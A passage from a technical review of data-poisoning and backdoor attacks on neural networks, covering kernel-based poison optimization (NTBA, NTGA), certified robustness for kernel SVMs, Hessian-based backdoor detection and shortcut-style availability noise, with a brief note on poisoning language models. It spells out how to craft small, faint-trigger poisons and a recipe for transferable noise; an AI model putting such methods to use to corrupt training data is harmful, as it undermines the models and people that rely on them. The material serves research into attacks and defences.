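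Of the two weak kernels, the infinite-width kernel did better than the initial one, as it also did in Vyas and colleagues' comparison on ordinary images. However, Hayase and Oh give a single figure for each case, without a range, so the small differences near the bottom of the scale may be due to chance. They also used the formula for complete training throughout, so their results don't show how the infinite-width kernel would have done at the shorter training times that worked best for Yuan and Wu.

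The starting images matter as much as the kernel. The attacker has to start near real photographs and then change them, and doing only one of these works worse than adding random triggered trucks. Carefully chosen starting images scored only 16.2% without further changes, so using the kernel to choose them did not by itself produce better poisons for the network.

Hayase and Oh also took the kernel from different points in clean training. A single epoch greatly raised the success rate, which fits the fast early change in the kernel that Fort and colleagues measured. Longer training always raised it further until the network stopped changing, so the last kernel worked best in this experiment. An attacker might not expect this, since the victim goes through all the earlier kernels too.

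### From kernel to network

For poisons made with the trained network's kernel, the success rates on new images depended on how many the attacker added. The figures are percentages for the striped trigger:

| Number of poisons | NTBA on the kernel | NTBA on the network | Random triggered trucks on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 35.2 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 95.2 | 72.1 | 21.3 |
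| 30 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 49.6 |

A single poison almost completely backdoors the kernel but barely affects the network. The gap in success rate is 74 points for one poison, 23 for ten and 6 for thirty. Even so, 30 optimized images had a slightly higher success rate than 300 random ones, which reached 89.3%. The kernel is useful for choosing which images to add, although it predicts the success rate of a small attack poorly.

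The gap between the kernel and the network is even wider on the triggered images the attacker used to design the poisons. With one poison, the attack succeeded on 100% of these images against the kernel and 0.2% against the network. With ten, its success rate against the network was 65.2%, below the 72.1% on new images, even though a model usually does better on the examples used to design it than on new ones. Hayase and Oh believe that a network's predictions are harder to change close to its training points, but they leave the question open.

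Hayase and Oh repeated the experiment with a 3×3-pixel checkered patch as the trigger. Ten poisons had a success rate of 79.8% on the kernel and 36.0% on the network, and thirty had 82.3% and 65.5%. This is still far better than the same number of random patched images, but 100 random ones reached 73.4%, more than the thirty poisons. The optimization left the patch unchanged in some of the poisons. They think it got stuck there, so the kernel does not account for all of the weakness.

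Hayase and Oh got stronger results with ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. They trained a version with about 28 million weights to tell slot machines from Australian terriers, two classes from ImageNet. When they trained it from scratch, one optimized poison gave a success rate of 100%, but one random triggered image gave 46%, so this network was easy to backdoor even without optimization. When they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, one optimized poison had no effect, three gave 60% against 16% for random images, and ten gave 96% against 74%. These rates come from only 50 test images, so each image counts for two percentage points.

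An attacker may not have the whole training set. In another test on trucks and deer, Hayase and Oh designed ten poisons using part of the data, then trained the network on all of it. The attack's success rate fell from 96.3% when the poisons were designed with all the data to 94.7% with three quarters, 78.5% with half and 73.4% with one quarter. The 96.3% does not fit the main results, in which the attacker also had all the data but ten poisons gave 72.1% and thirty gave 90.7%. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains the difference. The decline is probably real, but the rates can't safely be compared with those from the other experiments.

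### Why a faint trigger makes a strong poison

The optimized poisons look like ordinary trucks with stripes fainter than the trigger's. The fewer poisons the attacker adds, the fainter the stripes become. This is surprising at first, since one might expect a stronger pattern to have a stronger effect on the network.

The case of a single poison has an exact formula, which begins with the features behind the kernel. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$, which for the NTK are its gradients, and $\psi(x)$ for the part of $\phi(x)$ that no combination of the clean training images' features can reproduce. For a clean training image, $\psi$ is zero. The function $\psi(x_p)\cdot\psi(x)$ is therefore zero on all the clean training images, and the model can add any multiple of it without disturbing its fit to them. To fit the poison $x_p$ with its label $y_p$ as well, it needs exactly the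 multiple that closes the gap between $y_p$ and the clean model's prediction $f(x_p)$. The prediction for a triggered image $x_a$ then changes by

$$\frac{\psi(x_p)\cdot\psi(x_a)}{\|\psi(x_p)\|^2}\,\big(y_p-f(x_p)\big).$$

If the poison is a training image plus a small perturbation, $\psi(x_p)$ grows roughly in proportion to the perturbation. Since $\psi(x_p)$ appears once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, halving the perturbation roughly doubles the effect on $x_a$.

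A linear model with two numbers per image shows why. The first number is +1 for a deer and −1 for a truck, and the second is the strength of the stripes, which is 0 in clean images and 1 with the full trigger. A model trained on clean images returns the first number. If we add one poison, a truck with stripes of strength $s$ and the label +1, the model has to raise its prediction for that image from −1 to +1. Only the stripes distinguish the poison from a clean truck, so the model gives them a weight of $2/s$. The weight is 2 when $s=1$ and 8 when $s=0.25$, so fainter stripes in the poison lead to a larger weight.

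The extra weight is useful because the trigger does not affect every image's features in the same way. Suppose that on some truck the full trigger has only a fifth of its usual effect in the direction learned from the poison. The poison with full stripes then moves the truck's prediction from −1 to only −0.6, so the attack fails, while the fainter poison moves it to +0.6, and the attack succeeds. With many poisons, most triggered images resemble at least one of them fairly closely, so each poison can use a larger perturbation. In Hayase and Oh's measurements, the average perturbation size grew with the number of poisons.

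The formula assumes that training runs to convergence, which may explain part of the gap between kernel and network. Suppose a poison and the clean truck image it came from have a similarity of 0.99. Their kernel matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.99 for the pattern in which their labels agree and 0.01 for the pattern in which they differ. Gradient descent learns the second pattern about 200 times more slowly, and the attack depends on it. A small eigenvalue also magnifies any error in the kernel, as it seems to have done in dataset distillation. NTBA makes its faintest poisons when it has only one or a few, and the network fell furthest short of the kernel in those cases. Hayase and Oh did not test this explanation.

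Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies a related case in which the attacker adds a tight cluster of mislabelled images close to the triggered test image. As these images get closer to the triggered image, they keep their effect on a kernel model, but the curvature they add to the loss, which a defender could use to detect them, vanishes. Hayase and Oh's argument instead concerns the distance to the clean image.

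Granziol also trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with one percent of the images poisoned. During training, the triggered images of every class moved into a compact region near the attacker's class in the last layer. NTBA takes its kernel from a network trained without the poison, so the kernel reflects the features the victim learns from clean data but not how the poison changes them.

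### The comparison with a Laplace kernel

The argument about faint triggers applies to kernel regression with any smooth features, not just those of neural networks. Hayase and Oh therefore ran the same optimization against the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|/\sigma}$, a standard similarity score that decreases with distance at a rate set by σ. Both models kept 93% accuracy on clean images. One poison backdoored the NTK completely on the images used to design it, while ten poisons achieved only 11% success against the Laplace kernel.

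Hayase and Oh cite proofs that the NTK of a fully connected network is equivalent to a Laplace kernel if all the inputs lie on a sphere, meaning they have equal length. Without this restriction, as one input moves away from another, their Laplace similarity falls towards zero, but their NTK similarity eventually increases linearly. Under the NTK, a training example can therefore have a large effect on images far from it.

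They illustrate this with an invented dataset of 402 clean points in three dimensions. The first coordinate runs from −100 to 100 and represents the variety of the data, the second is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and the third is zero until the trigger raises it to 1. The attacker adds one poison in the middle of the negative class. With the Laplace kernel, the best poison carries the full trigger and flips only one test point, because the poison's influence is negligible more than 10 units away. With the NTK, a poison whose third coordinate is one millionth flips all the test points.

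Hayase and Oh infer that networks are vulnerable to small backdoors because their kernels give distant examples so much influence, though they call the claim about distance a conjecture. The evidence for this vulnerability is stronger for kernels than for the networks themselves. The illustrations use the infinite-width kernel of a small network, and in the ablation an infinite-width kernel was a bad model of the victim. The single poison that worked so well against the NTK raised the attack's success rate on the WideResNet only from 5.5% to 11.0%. Of the real networks, only the ConvNeXt trained from scratch was as fragile as the theory suggests.

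### What the attacker has to know

All these experiments, in both the main text and the appendix, take the kernel from the victim's own architecture. In Yuan and Wu's terms this is a gray-box attack, so the results cannot show that a trained network's kernel would be a good surrogate for an unknown victim. The features that make the kernel accurate for one architecture might make it less accurate for another, or different networks might learn similar enough features from the same photographs for the poisons to transfer.

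The tasks also have only two classes each, and Hayase and Oh changed the WideResNet to suit the method. They left out batch normalization, which their kernel software did not support, and used a smooth nonlinearity because the attack has to differentiate the network's gradients again with respect to the pixels.

The NTBA paper names the amount of computation as the method's main limitation, since it grows with the cube of the number of training images, as it does for NTGA. The optimization took between 5 and 12 hours on four large graphics processors for about 8,000 images.

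### How well a trained kernel stands in for its network

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested trained networks' kernels as a way to explain a network's decision by pointing to the training images behind it. Such an explanation makes sense only if the kernel model makes the same decisions as the network. Their main kernel sums the products of two images' gradients over all classes and scales the result so that each image has a similarity of 1 to itself. They trained a linear classifier on these similarities, using the network's own training data.

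They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the test images. Each model's ranking ordered the images by its confidence in the right answer. τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, τ was 0.776, which means the two models put about 89% of all pairs of images in the same order. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, including a language model, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88.

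These measurements also confirm that accuracy is a weak test of a surrogate. Engel and colleagues tried six kernels on ResNet18, and all the resulting models came within about half a point of the network's accuracy, but their τ ranged from 0.407 to 0.776.

Engel and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images by adding a yellow square and giving them the attacker's label, then trained a 21-layer convolutional network on the full training set. The main kernel's τ was 0.643 on clean test images and 0.569 on test images with the square. An approximation that takes less compute, the weakest of the six on ResNet18, did better than the main kernel on the images with the square, with a τ of 0.665. Kernels may therefore rank differently as surrogates once the data is poisoned.

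They then used each kernel to trace the backdoor to its source. For every test image, they found the five most similar training images and flagged the test image if at least three were poisoned. With the main kernel, this method caught every image with the square and raised almost no false alarms. With a kernel built only from the network's last layer, it caught half of them, and fewer than 2% of its flags were correct. The gradients of the earlier layers evidently also contained information about the backdoor.

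The test was easy because the attacker had poisoned 5,000 images with the same conspicuous square. According to *Delta-Influence*, leading attribution methods, including TRAK, often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisoned data responsible. Engel and colleagues adapted TRAK's random projections to make their less computationally demanding kernels practical.

Tracing a poison is also easier than designing one, because the defender's kernel comes from a network that has already trained on the poison. Engel and colleagues found that a related kind of kernel classifier failed to reproduce the network's behaviour on adversarial examples, and they expect their own surrogates to have the same weakness. NTBA's poisons, which the attacker optimized against a kernel, did transfer to the network, but the optimization had to start near real photographs, and the poisons transferred poorly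 when there were few of them.

### Attacks that use the trained network directly

Later attacks still use the trained network but not the kernel matrix. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how a slight change to a training example would shift the trained weights. The optimality condition gives this shift for convex learners, but it has to be approximated for a large network. Rosser and colleagues report that small edits to 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, about 100 images, can be competitive with inserting explicit poisons. They also report transfer across architectures, which Hayase and Oh did not test.

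How well the method works seems to depend on the kind of network and the length of training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that Infusion's effects are reliable only for images, and that in transformers and language models they shrink as training continues. An estimate made at one set of weights is likely to lose accuracy as the weights change, and the same concern applies to any kernel frozen at one point in training.

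Other researchers have returned to differentiating through training itself, which Hayase and Oh had rejected as too computationally demanding, citing earlier work that found the resulting gradients too noisy to be useful. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) avoids the noise by altering the training procedure so that its outcome responds more smoothly to changes in the data. When the attacker controlled 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training examples, this method lowered test accuracy from about 92% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. It still lowered accuracy by ten points when the network was trained in the original, less smooth way. An attacker who knows the victim's training procedure well enough to run it may therefore no longer need a kernel, which would leave the surrogate most useful to attackers who lack that knowledge.

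## What can be proved about poisoned kernel models

A defender can use the same kernel formula that an attacker uses to find one harmful poison to examine how much harm any poison within a given budget could do. If even the worst one leaves a prediction unchanged, the defender has a certificate, a proof that no permitted change to the training data would alter that prediction.

The easiest case is an attacker who can only flip labels, against a victim that uses kernel regression to separate two classes. The weights of the vote don't depend on the labels, so flipping one label changes the prediction by twice that image's contribution. The most damaging flips are therefore to the images that contribute most to the current answer. In the cat-and-dog example, the cat's weight was 0.8 and the dog's was 0, so flipping the cat's label turns the prediction from 0.8 to −0.8, while flipping the dog's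 label changes nothing. Certificates are harder to compute when the attacker changes the inputs, because the weights then change too.

### A certificate for altered inputs

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, solved this problem for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on the soft-margin loss. This loss penalizes an output that falls short of +1 or −1 on the correct side, and also penalizes large weights in the last layer. Chen and colleagues had shown in 2021 that such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) with the NTK as its kernel. The SVM gives each of the $m$ labelled examples a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant $C$, by solving

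$$\min_{\alpha}\; -\sum_{i}\alpha_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}y_iy_j\,\alpha_i\alpha_j\,Q_{ij},$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is the NTK similarity of examples $i$ and $j$. Its prediction for a test example $t$ is $\sum_i y_i\alpha_iQ_{ti}$, and the sign gives the class.

The certificate takes five steps:

1. Bound every similarity. The features enter the NTK only through inner products. If the attacker can change each of the $d$ features of two examples by up to δ, their inner product changes by at most $\delta\|x_i\|_1+\delta\|x_j\|_1+d\delta^2$. Carrying these limits through the layers gives a lowest and highest possible value for each $Q_{ij}$.
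2. Replace training with its optimality conditions. The SVM's problem is convex, so these conditions identify its solutions exactly. An example with $\alpha_i=0$ must have an output of at least 1 on the correct side, one with $\alpha_i=C$ an output of at most 1, and any other an output of exactly 1.
3. Use two yes/no variables per labelled example to record which of these cases applies.
4. Replace each product $\alpha_jQ_{ij}$ with a new variable that can take any value the limits on $Q_{ij}$ allow. All the remaining constraints are then linear.
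5. Have a solver find the prediction least favourable to the original class. If it still has the original sign, no permitted poison can change the class.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem with mature solvers. Because of step 4, the program can fail to certify a prediction even when no attack can change it, as the cat and dog example shows. Without poison, the SVM sets both α's to 2 and predicts 0.8 for the new cat. Suppose the attacker can shift the similarity between any two different images by up to 0.1. The program's minimum is then 0.24, which certifies the answer "cat". With shifts of up to 0.15, the minimum is −0.04, so there is no certificate. But the program reaches that minimum by using a cat–dog similarity of 0.35 in one equation and 0.65 in another. With the same value in both, the prediction never falls below 0.15, so the answer stays "cat".

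Gosch and colleagues applied the method to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using each node's features and those of its neighbours. These tasks suit the method because few nodes have labels. A two-class version of Cora-ML, a set of linked scientific papers, had 20 labelled and 1,215 unlabelled nodes, and a two-class version of WikiCS had 20 labelled and 4,640 unlabelled nodes. They also used the full Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes per class, and artificial graphs of 200 nodes. The attacker could perturb between 1% and 100% of either the labelled or the unlabelled nodes, and in the backdoor settings could also perturb the test node.

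Even when the attacker could perturb every labelled node, the method certified some predictions. All the graph networks had higher certified accuracy (the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps correct) than a fully connected network, which ignores the links. When the attacker could perturb only a tenth of the unlabelled nodes in two-class Cora-ML, nearly all the graph networks still did better for δ up to about 0.1, even though the fully connected network was immune to the poison because it never trains on unlabelled nodes. Gosch and colleagues also attacked the SVM by differentiating through its training. The certificates were close to the attack's results for small δ but further from them for large δ.

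### Exact certificates for flipped labels

Flipping labels leaves the kernel unchanged, so the defender knows every similarity exactly. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses this to make the method exact instead of conservative. Each new product in the program multiplies a label of +1 or −1 by a bounded number, which linear constraints can express without approximation. The program therefore finds the true worst case for the same infinitely wide, fully trained victim.

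With 20 labelled nodes in two-class Cora-ML, an attacker who controls 5% of the labels can flip one. Allowing one flip reduced certified accuracy to 79.1% for APPNP, a graph network that spreads its predictions along the links, to 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another graph network, and to 22.7% for the fully connected network. With four flips, no prediction of any model could be certified.

These figures are for an attacker who can choose different flips for each test node. In practice the victim trains once, so the attacker must use one set of flips for all test nodes. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore computed collective certificates, which give the minimum share of test predictions guaranteed to stay unchanged under any single set of flips. The table shows this share in percent, averaged over samples of 50 test nodes from two-class Cora-ML. The share includes both correct and incorrect predictions.

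| Victim | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (averages neighbours' features in each layer) | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| SGC (GCN without the nonlinearity) | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 |
| Fully connected | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |

The damage then levels off. SGC lost 25.6 points when the number of flips rose from one to two, but only 0.8 when it rose from four to five. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other datasets and don't know the cause. The ranking of the networks also changed from one dataset to another.

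The label method needs three binary variables per labelled example, and solving time can grow exponentially with their number, so the method can handle graphs only up to about the size of Cora-ML. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the method for altered inputs would need 100,000 binary variables and about 2.5 billion others, so nobody can currently certify a victim like Yuan and Wu's this way. The certificates also assume complete training, whereas NTGA did most of its damage to deep networks at short training times.

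### From the certificate to a finite network

Both papers report results only for the infinite-width limit. For a network whose narrowest layer has $h$ neurons, they cite a bound on how far its output can differ from the SVM's. The bound shrinks in proportion to $\ln h/\sqrt h$ and holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The factor $\ln h/\sqrt h$ is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million, but an unspecified constant multiplies it, so the bound can't be used to calculate how wide a network must be to keep the difference small.

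The SVM's certificate carries over to the network only if their outputs differ by less than the distance between the SVM's worst-case prediction and zero. In the cat-and-dog example with shifts of 0.1, that distance is 0.24. The outputs would have to stay this close for every training set the attacker could produce, because the defender doesn't know which one the victim will get.

The proof of equivalence also requires the kernel to stay constant throughout training, but it changes in the ordinary image networks that researchers have measured. If the kernel changes, a poison can affect how it changes, and the limits on similarity from step 1 no longer apply. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the certificate becomes "incomplete" for a finite network that is not wide enough, by which they mean that it underestimates robustness. It can also overestimate robustness, since the network may change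 its answer where the SVM does not, so a certificate for the kernel does not guarantee that the network is robust. An attacker has an easier task, since a single poison that works on the network is enough.

### When a backdoor shows in the loss

Granziol asks whether a defender could detect a backdoor from the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the loss curves most. The theory covers kernel ridge regression, which is fully trained kernel regression with squared error and a penalty λ on complexity. The attacker adds $m$ nearly identical poisons with label $y$ at a point ζ close to the triggered image $x_0$. If they dominate the prediction there, they change it by

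$$\Delta f=k(x_0,\zeta)\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+k(\zeta,\zeta)\,m}\;y.$$

The effect is proportional to the number of poisons at first and later levels off. The same poisons add curvature of

$$\frac{\|\nabla_x k(x_0,\zeta)\|^2}{k(x_0,\zeta)^2}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

in a single direction. Doubling the effect quadruples the curvature, so a strong enough attack should make the top eigenvector line up with the poison.

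Whether this happens in time to help the defender depends on the first factor. For the kernel $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two images and $\ell$ sets the scale, this factor equals $r^2/\ell^4$. Moving the poisons from a distance of $\ell$ to $\ell/10$ raises their effect by 64% and divides the curvature by about 37. With a linear kernel, the attacker can't hide this way.

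The proof needs a smooth kernel. With the Laplace kernel $e^{-r/\sigma}$, which has a cusp at zero distance, the factor stays at $1/\sigma^2$ however close the poisons are. The NTK of a ReLU network, the most common kind, has a similar cusp, so the hidden regime doesn't carry over directly to it. Granziol connects the theory to finite networks through the gathering of triggered images near the attacker's class in the last layer, but this is feature learning, which can't happen with a fixed kernel.

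The evidence from finite networks comes from a 110-layer residual network trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the share of poisoned images increased, the backdoor began to work before the top eigenvector lined up with the trigger, as the theory predicts. At higher shares, a noisy copy of the trigger was visible in the eigenvector. In some runs, the trigger matched the second or third eigenvector better than the first, so a defender who checks only the first could miss it. A trigger that slightly warps the whole image is harder to see by eye but was easier to detect this way.

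As a defence, Granziol adds a penalty on the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. In the kernel model, the penalty provably makes the victim fit its training data less well. The table shows accuracy and attack success, in percent, with 2% of the images poisoned and with data augmentation:

| Strength of the penalty | 90 epochs: accuracy, attack success | 450 epochs: accuracy, attack success |
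|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85, 82.10 | 84.19, 88.18 |
| 30,000 | 79.18, 71.96 | 82.28, 81.99 |
| 100,000 | 75.17, 6.63 | 79.05, 70.68 |

Granziol says that combining the penalty with augmentation produces the first networks known to be immune to poisoning, but these results don't support so strong a claim. The attack failed in only one run, which was about four points less accurate than the run with the next weaker penalty, and the attack succeeded again when training lasted five times as long.

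### Does feature learning make backdoors cheaper?

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, compare a model that learns a feature with one that does not. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and changes the labels. The victim is a single neuron,

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c,$$

trained to the minimum of squared error on unlimited data from two overlapping Gaussian clouds. In the lazy case β is zero and the model is linear. In the feature-learning case, the direction $u$ points along the trigger, after an adjustment for the noise.

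The linear model learns a weight along the trigger proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input is shifted by $\alpha$ in that direction, so its output changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. In the feature learner, the quadratic term has a coefficient proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the trigger contributes another factor of $\alpha^2$, so the output changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^4$. For a fixed success rate, the linear model therefore needs a trigger strength proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$, and the feature learner needs one proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$. With a hundredth as many poisons, the trigger must be 10 times as strong for the linear model but only about 3 times as strong for the feature learner. If the clean model is 93% accurate and the poison rate is 1%, the formulas for small $\pi$ imply that 90% success requires a trigger of about 25 standard deviations of the noise for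 the linear model and about 6 for the feature learner.

Fixing $u$ along the trigger is an idealization. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ as well, its overlap with the ideal direction was between 0.64 and 0.95. They confirmed the two power laws on artificial data and on points drawn from Gaussians with the means and covariances of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 classes, but not on the images themselves. The experiment with an actual neural network compared lazy and feature-learning training on the same four datasets, and feature learning needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction.

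Seddik and Seddik connect their result to a finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that the number of documents needed to poison a language model hardly grows with the size of its training corpus. The law explains this only in part, because if the corpus grows 10,000-fold and the number of poisons stays the same, poisoning the feature learner still requires a trigger 10 times as strong.

The theorem also doesn't show that NTK regression needs the larger trigger. A single neuron with a frozen random direction is nearly linear when the input has many dimensions, but an infinitely wide network combines many such neurons, and its kernel can represent quadratic functions. With unlimited data, NTK regression could learn the quadratic detector too. The kernel can even be easier to poison than the network when the attacker optimizes the poisons, as with Hayase and Oh's single poison, which worked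 on the kernel but hardly at all on the network.

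## Why poisons made against a kernel transfer

A poison that works on a kernel can fail on a network, as Hayase and Oh's single backdoor image did. But NTGA's poisons, given a suitable $t$, harmed every finite network that Yuan and Wu trained, including two deep convolutional designs quite unlike the surrogates. Yuan and Wu attribute this to the surrogate's infinite width, which they think makes it representative of many networks and gives it a smooth loss. Other experiments point to a simpler cause. NTGA gives the images of each class a faint shared pattern, and most networks learn to recognize that pattern instead of the object.

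### Averaging over many networks

NTGA's formula predicts the average output of networks with random initial weights, so the attacker does not fit the poison to one particular set of initial weights. This is a good reason to expect the poison to transfer between networks of the same architecture. For other architectures, Yuan and Wu appeal to the universal approximation theorem, according to which a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. They conclude that infinitely wide networks can "cover target networks of any weights and architectures".

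The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. A poison acts through training, which selects one of the functions the network could represent. Two learners that can represent the same functions may learn very different ones from the same data.

For example, the kernel $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two inputs, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, whatever the value of $\ell$. Suppose that each input is a single number, the training set has a clean example at 0 with label −1, and the attacker adds a poison at 1 with label +1. The kernels with $\ell=1$ and $\ell=0.3$ both fit the two examples exactly. For a test input at 2, however, the first predicts 1.20 and the second 0.004, so the poison determines the first prediction but hardly affects the second.

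Hayase and Oh's comparison on photographs supports the same point. The NTK and the Laplace kernel were equally accurate on clean images, but only the NTK was easy to backdoor.

The test on 1,200 kernels in Yuan and Wu's supplement supports the averaging argument only within one family of networks. The victims differed in depth and initial weight variance, but all were infinitely wide and fully connected, so their kernels depend only on the inner products between images. A perturbation that increases the inner products between cat and dog images is likely to harm every victim, whether or not the surrogate represents networks in general.

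### A smoother surrogate

Yuan and Wu's other explanation depends on how smoothly the surrogate's validation loss varies with the training pixels. If this loss surface is jagged, the attacker's gradient ascent may end on a narrow peak that the victim's loss surface lacks. A smooth surface has broad peaks, so a poison near the top of one is more likely to cause high loss in the victim too.

Yuan and Wu computed the Hessian $H$ of the loss with respect to the training pixels. If the attacker moves the pixels by δ, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, so when $H$ is small, the initial gradient direction stays accurate over larger changes to the pixels. They compared the 100 largest eigenvalues of $H$ for fully connected networks with 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer and convolutional networks with 16 to 512 channels. The eigenvalues were more even in wider networks, and Yuan and Wu suggest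 that infinitely wide surrogates could therefore transfer best.

This evidence is correlational and indirect. Eigenvalues can be even without being small, since a hundred eigenvalues of 10,000 would be perfectly even and describe a very curved surface. The Hessian measurements also don't show how much poisons damage victims. Measuring that would require making poisons with each width and testing them.

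Their second piece of evidence is that one large step can work almost as well as ten small ones. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the two CIFAR-10 victims whose architecture matches the surrogate's:

| Surrogate and victim | Steps | t = 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-FNN against fully connected, Erf | 10 | 36.05 | 35.01 | 32.57 | 25.95 | 20.63 | 43.61 |
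| GP-FNN against fully connected, Erf | 1 | 35.90 | 34.64 | 32.62 | 28.78 | 26.44 | 39.69 |
| GP-CNN against convolutional | 10 | 41.17 | 40.52 | 42.28 | 47.64 | 48.19 | 65.59 |
| GP-CNN against convolutional | 1 | 40.60 | 39.97 | 43.95 | 51.42 | 51.89 | 59.29 |

For $t$ up to 64, the number of gradient ascent steps hardly matters. At 512 and 4,096, the nine extra steps strengthen the poison by three to six points. At infinite $t$, they weaken it by four points against one victim and six against the other. The extra steps should have raised the surrogate's loss, so the attacker was probably exploiting details of the fully trained kernel that the finite networks did not share.

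The Return Favor Attack uses an ordinary finite network as its surrogate, yet one step worked about as well as ten. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected victim's accuracy was 37.83% after one step and 37.79% after ten, and the convolutional victim's was 74.07% and 73.80%. This surrogate passes the one-step test, but its poison does little to the convolutional network, so passing the test cannot be what makes a poison transfer.

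The backdoor experiments also count against width as a general explanation. Yuan and Wu associate wider networks with smoothness, and the infinite-width kernel is the limit of that widening, but Hayase and Oh's poisons transferred far better from the kernel of a trained finite network. The effect of $t$ does not isolate the role of smoothness either, because a small $t$ limits how much the formula can magnify patterns with small eigenvalues, which probably makes both the loss smoother and the poison's patterns simpler.

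An attacker could vary smoothness alone by keeping one surrogate and averaging its gradient over small random shifts of the training pixels. This smooths the loss without changing the network, its width or $t$. If smoothness causes transfer, some averaging should make the poisons more harmful to other networks.

### A pattern for each class

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the perturbations instead of the surrogates. They took perturbations from four families of attack, including NTGA and DeepConfuse, gave each one the label of its image, and trained simple models to predict the label from the perturbation alone. A linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values, fitted NTGA's CIFAR-10 perturbations with 100% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for the clean images.

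Data that a linear classifier can fit perfectly is called linearly separable. A perfect fit means little when each image has more pixel values than there are images, because a linear classifier can then usually fit any labels. CIFAR-10 has tens of thousands of training images with only 3,072 values each, so the perfect fit reflects real structure in the perturbations.

A victim trains on the poisoned images, not on the perturbations alone, so Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted logistic regression to the poisoned images. It reached 99.79% training accuracy on images poisoned with NTGA, compared with 48.04% on clean images. The poisoned images are therefore almost linearly separable by label, even though people can hardly see the change.

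Yu and colleagues interpret such patterns as shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training set but not elsewhere. A well-known natural example is grass in photographs of cows. A network that recognizes cows by the grass fails when the grass is missing. Similarly, a network that has learned NTGA's patterns fails on clean photographs because they lack those patterns.

To test whether a shortcut is enough by itself, they made perturbations without any surrogate or optimization:

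1. Assign each class its own corner of a high-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class.
3. Turn each coordinate of that point into a flat patch of eight by eight pixels, and arrange the patches into an image.
4. Crop the result to size, scale it down to an average strength of about 6/255 and add it to the photograph.

Generating the synthetic noise took under three seconds for each dataset and used only the photographs' labels. The noise lowered ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.69% to 13.54%, DenseNet121's to 10.6% and VGG-11's to 28.3%. Yu and colleagues give 33.29% for NTGA on ResNet18, but the same figure appears in Yuan and Wu's paper, where the clean network was less accurate. The two attacks may therefore not have been tested under the same training conditions. When Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a pretrained ResNet50 on data poisoned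 by each attack, the gap was smaller, with accuracy at 47.30% for the synthetic noise and 55.32% for NTGA.

The synthetic attack transfers across architectures even though it does not use an infinitely wide network, average over initial weights or maximize a loss. None of these is therefore necessary for an attack on a whole dataset to transfer, though they may still help an attacker find suitable patterns.

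Two further results fit the shortcut account. When Yu and colleagues perturbed only one class, ResNet18 recognized 2.7% of that class's clean test images and 94.7% of the others, as expected if it relied on the pattern for that class alone. When they perturbed the whole training set, accuracy on clean images stayed low throughout training, whereas a network that learned real features before the shortcut would have done well for a while.

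### Separability is not quite the right property

Linear separability is not strictly sufficient for these attacks to work, although Yu and colleagues call it a sufficient condition. In their ablation, they drew a separate value for every pixel instead of every patch. The noise came from the same procedure for making separable points, but it no longer worked against networks trained with random crops and flips, whose test accuracy stayed high. They think the patches matter because they give neighbouring pixels similar values, as in natural images. A crop that shifts the image by two pixels leaves most of a large patch in place but completely scrambles per-pixel noise.

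Separability is not necessary either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' *autoregressive perturbations* calculate each pixel's change from the changes to nearby pixels, with a different rule for each class. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's tests, logistic regression reached only 48.75% on these images, about the same as on clean ones. A ResNet50 trained on them still had a test accuracy of 57.95%, close to NTGA's 55.32%.

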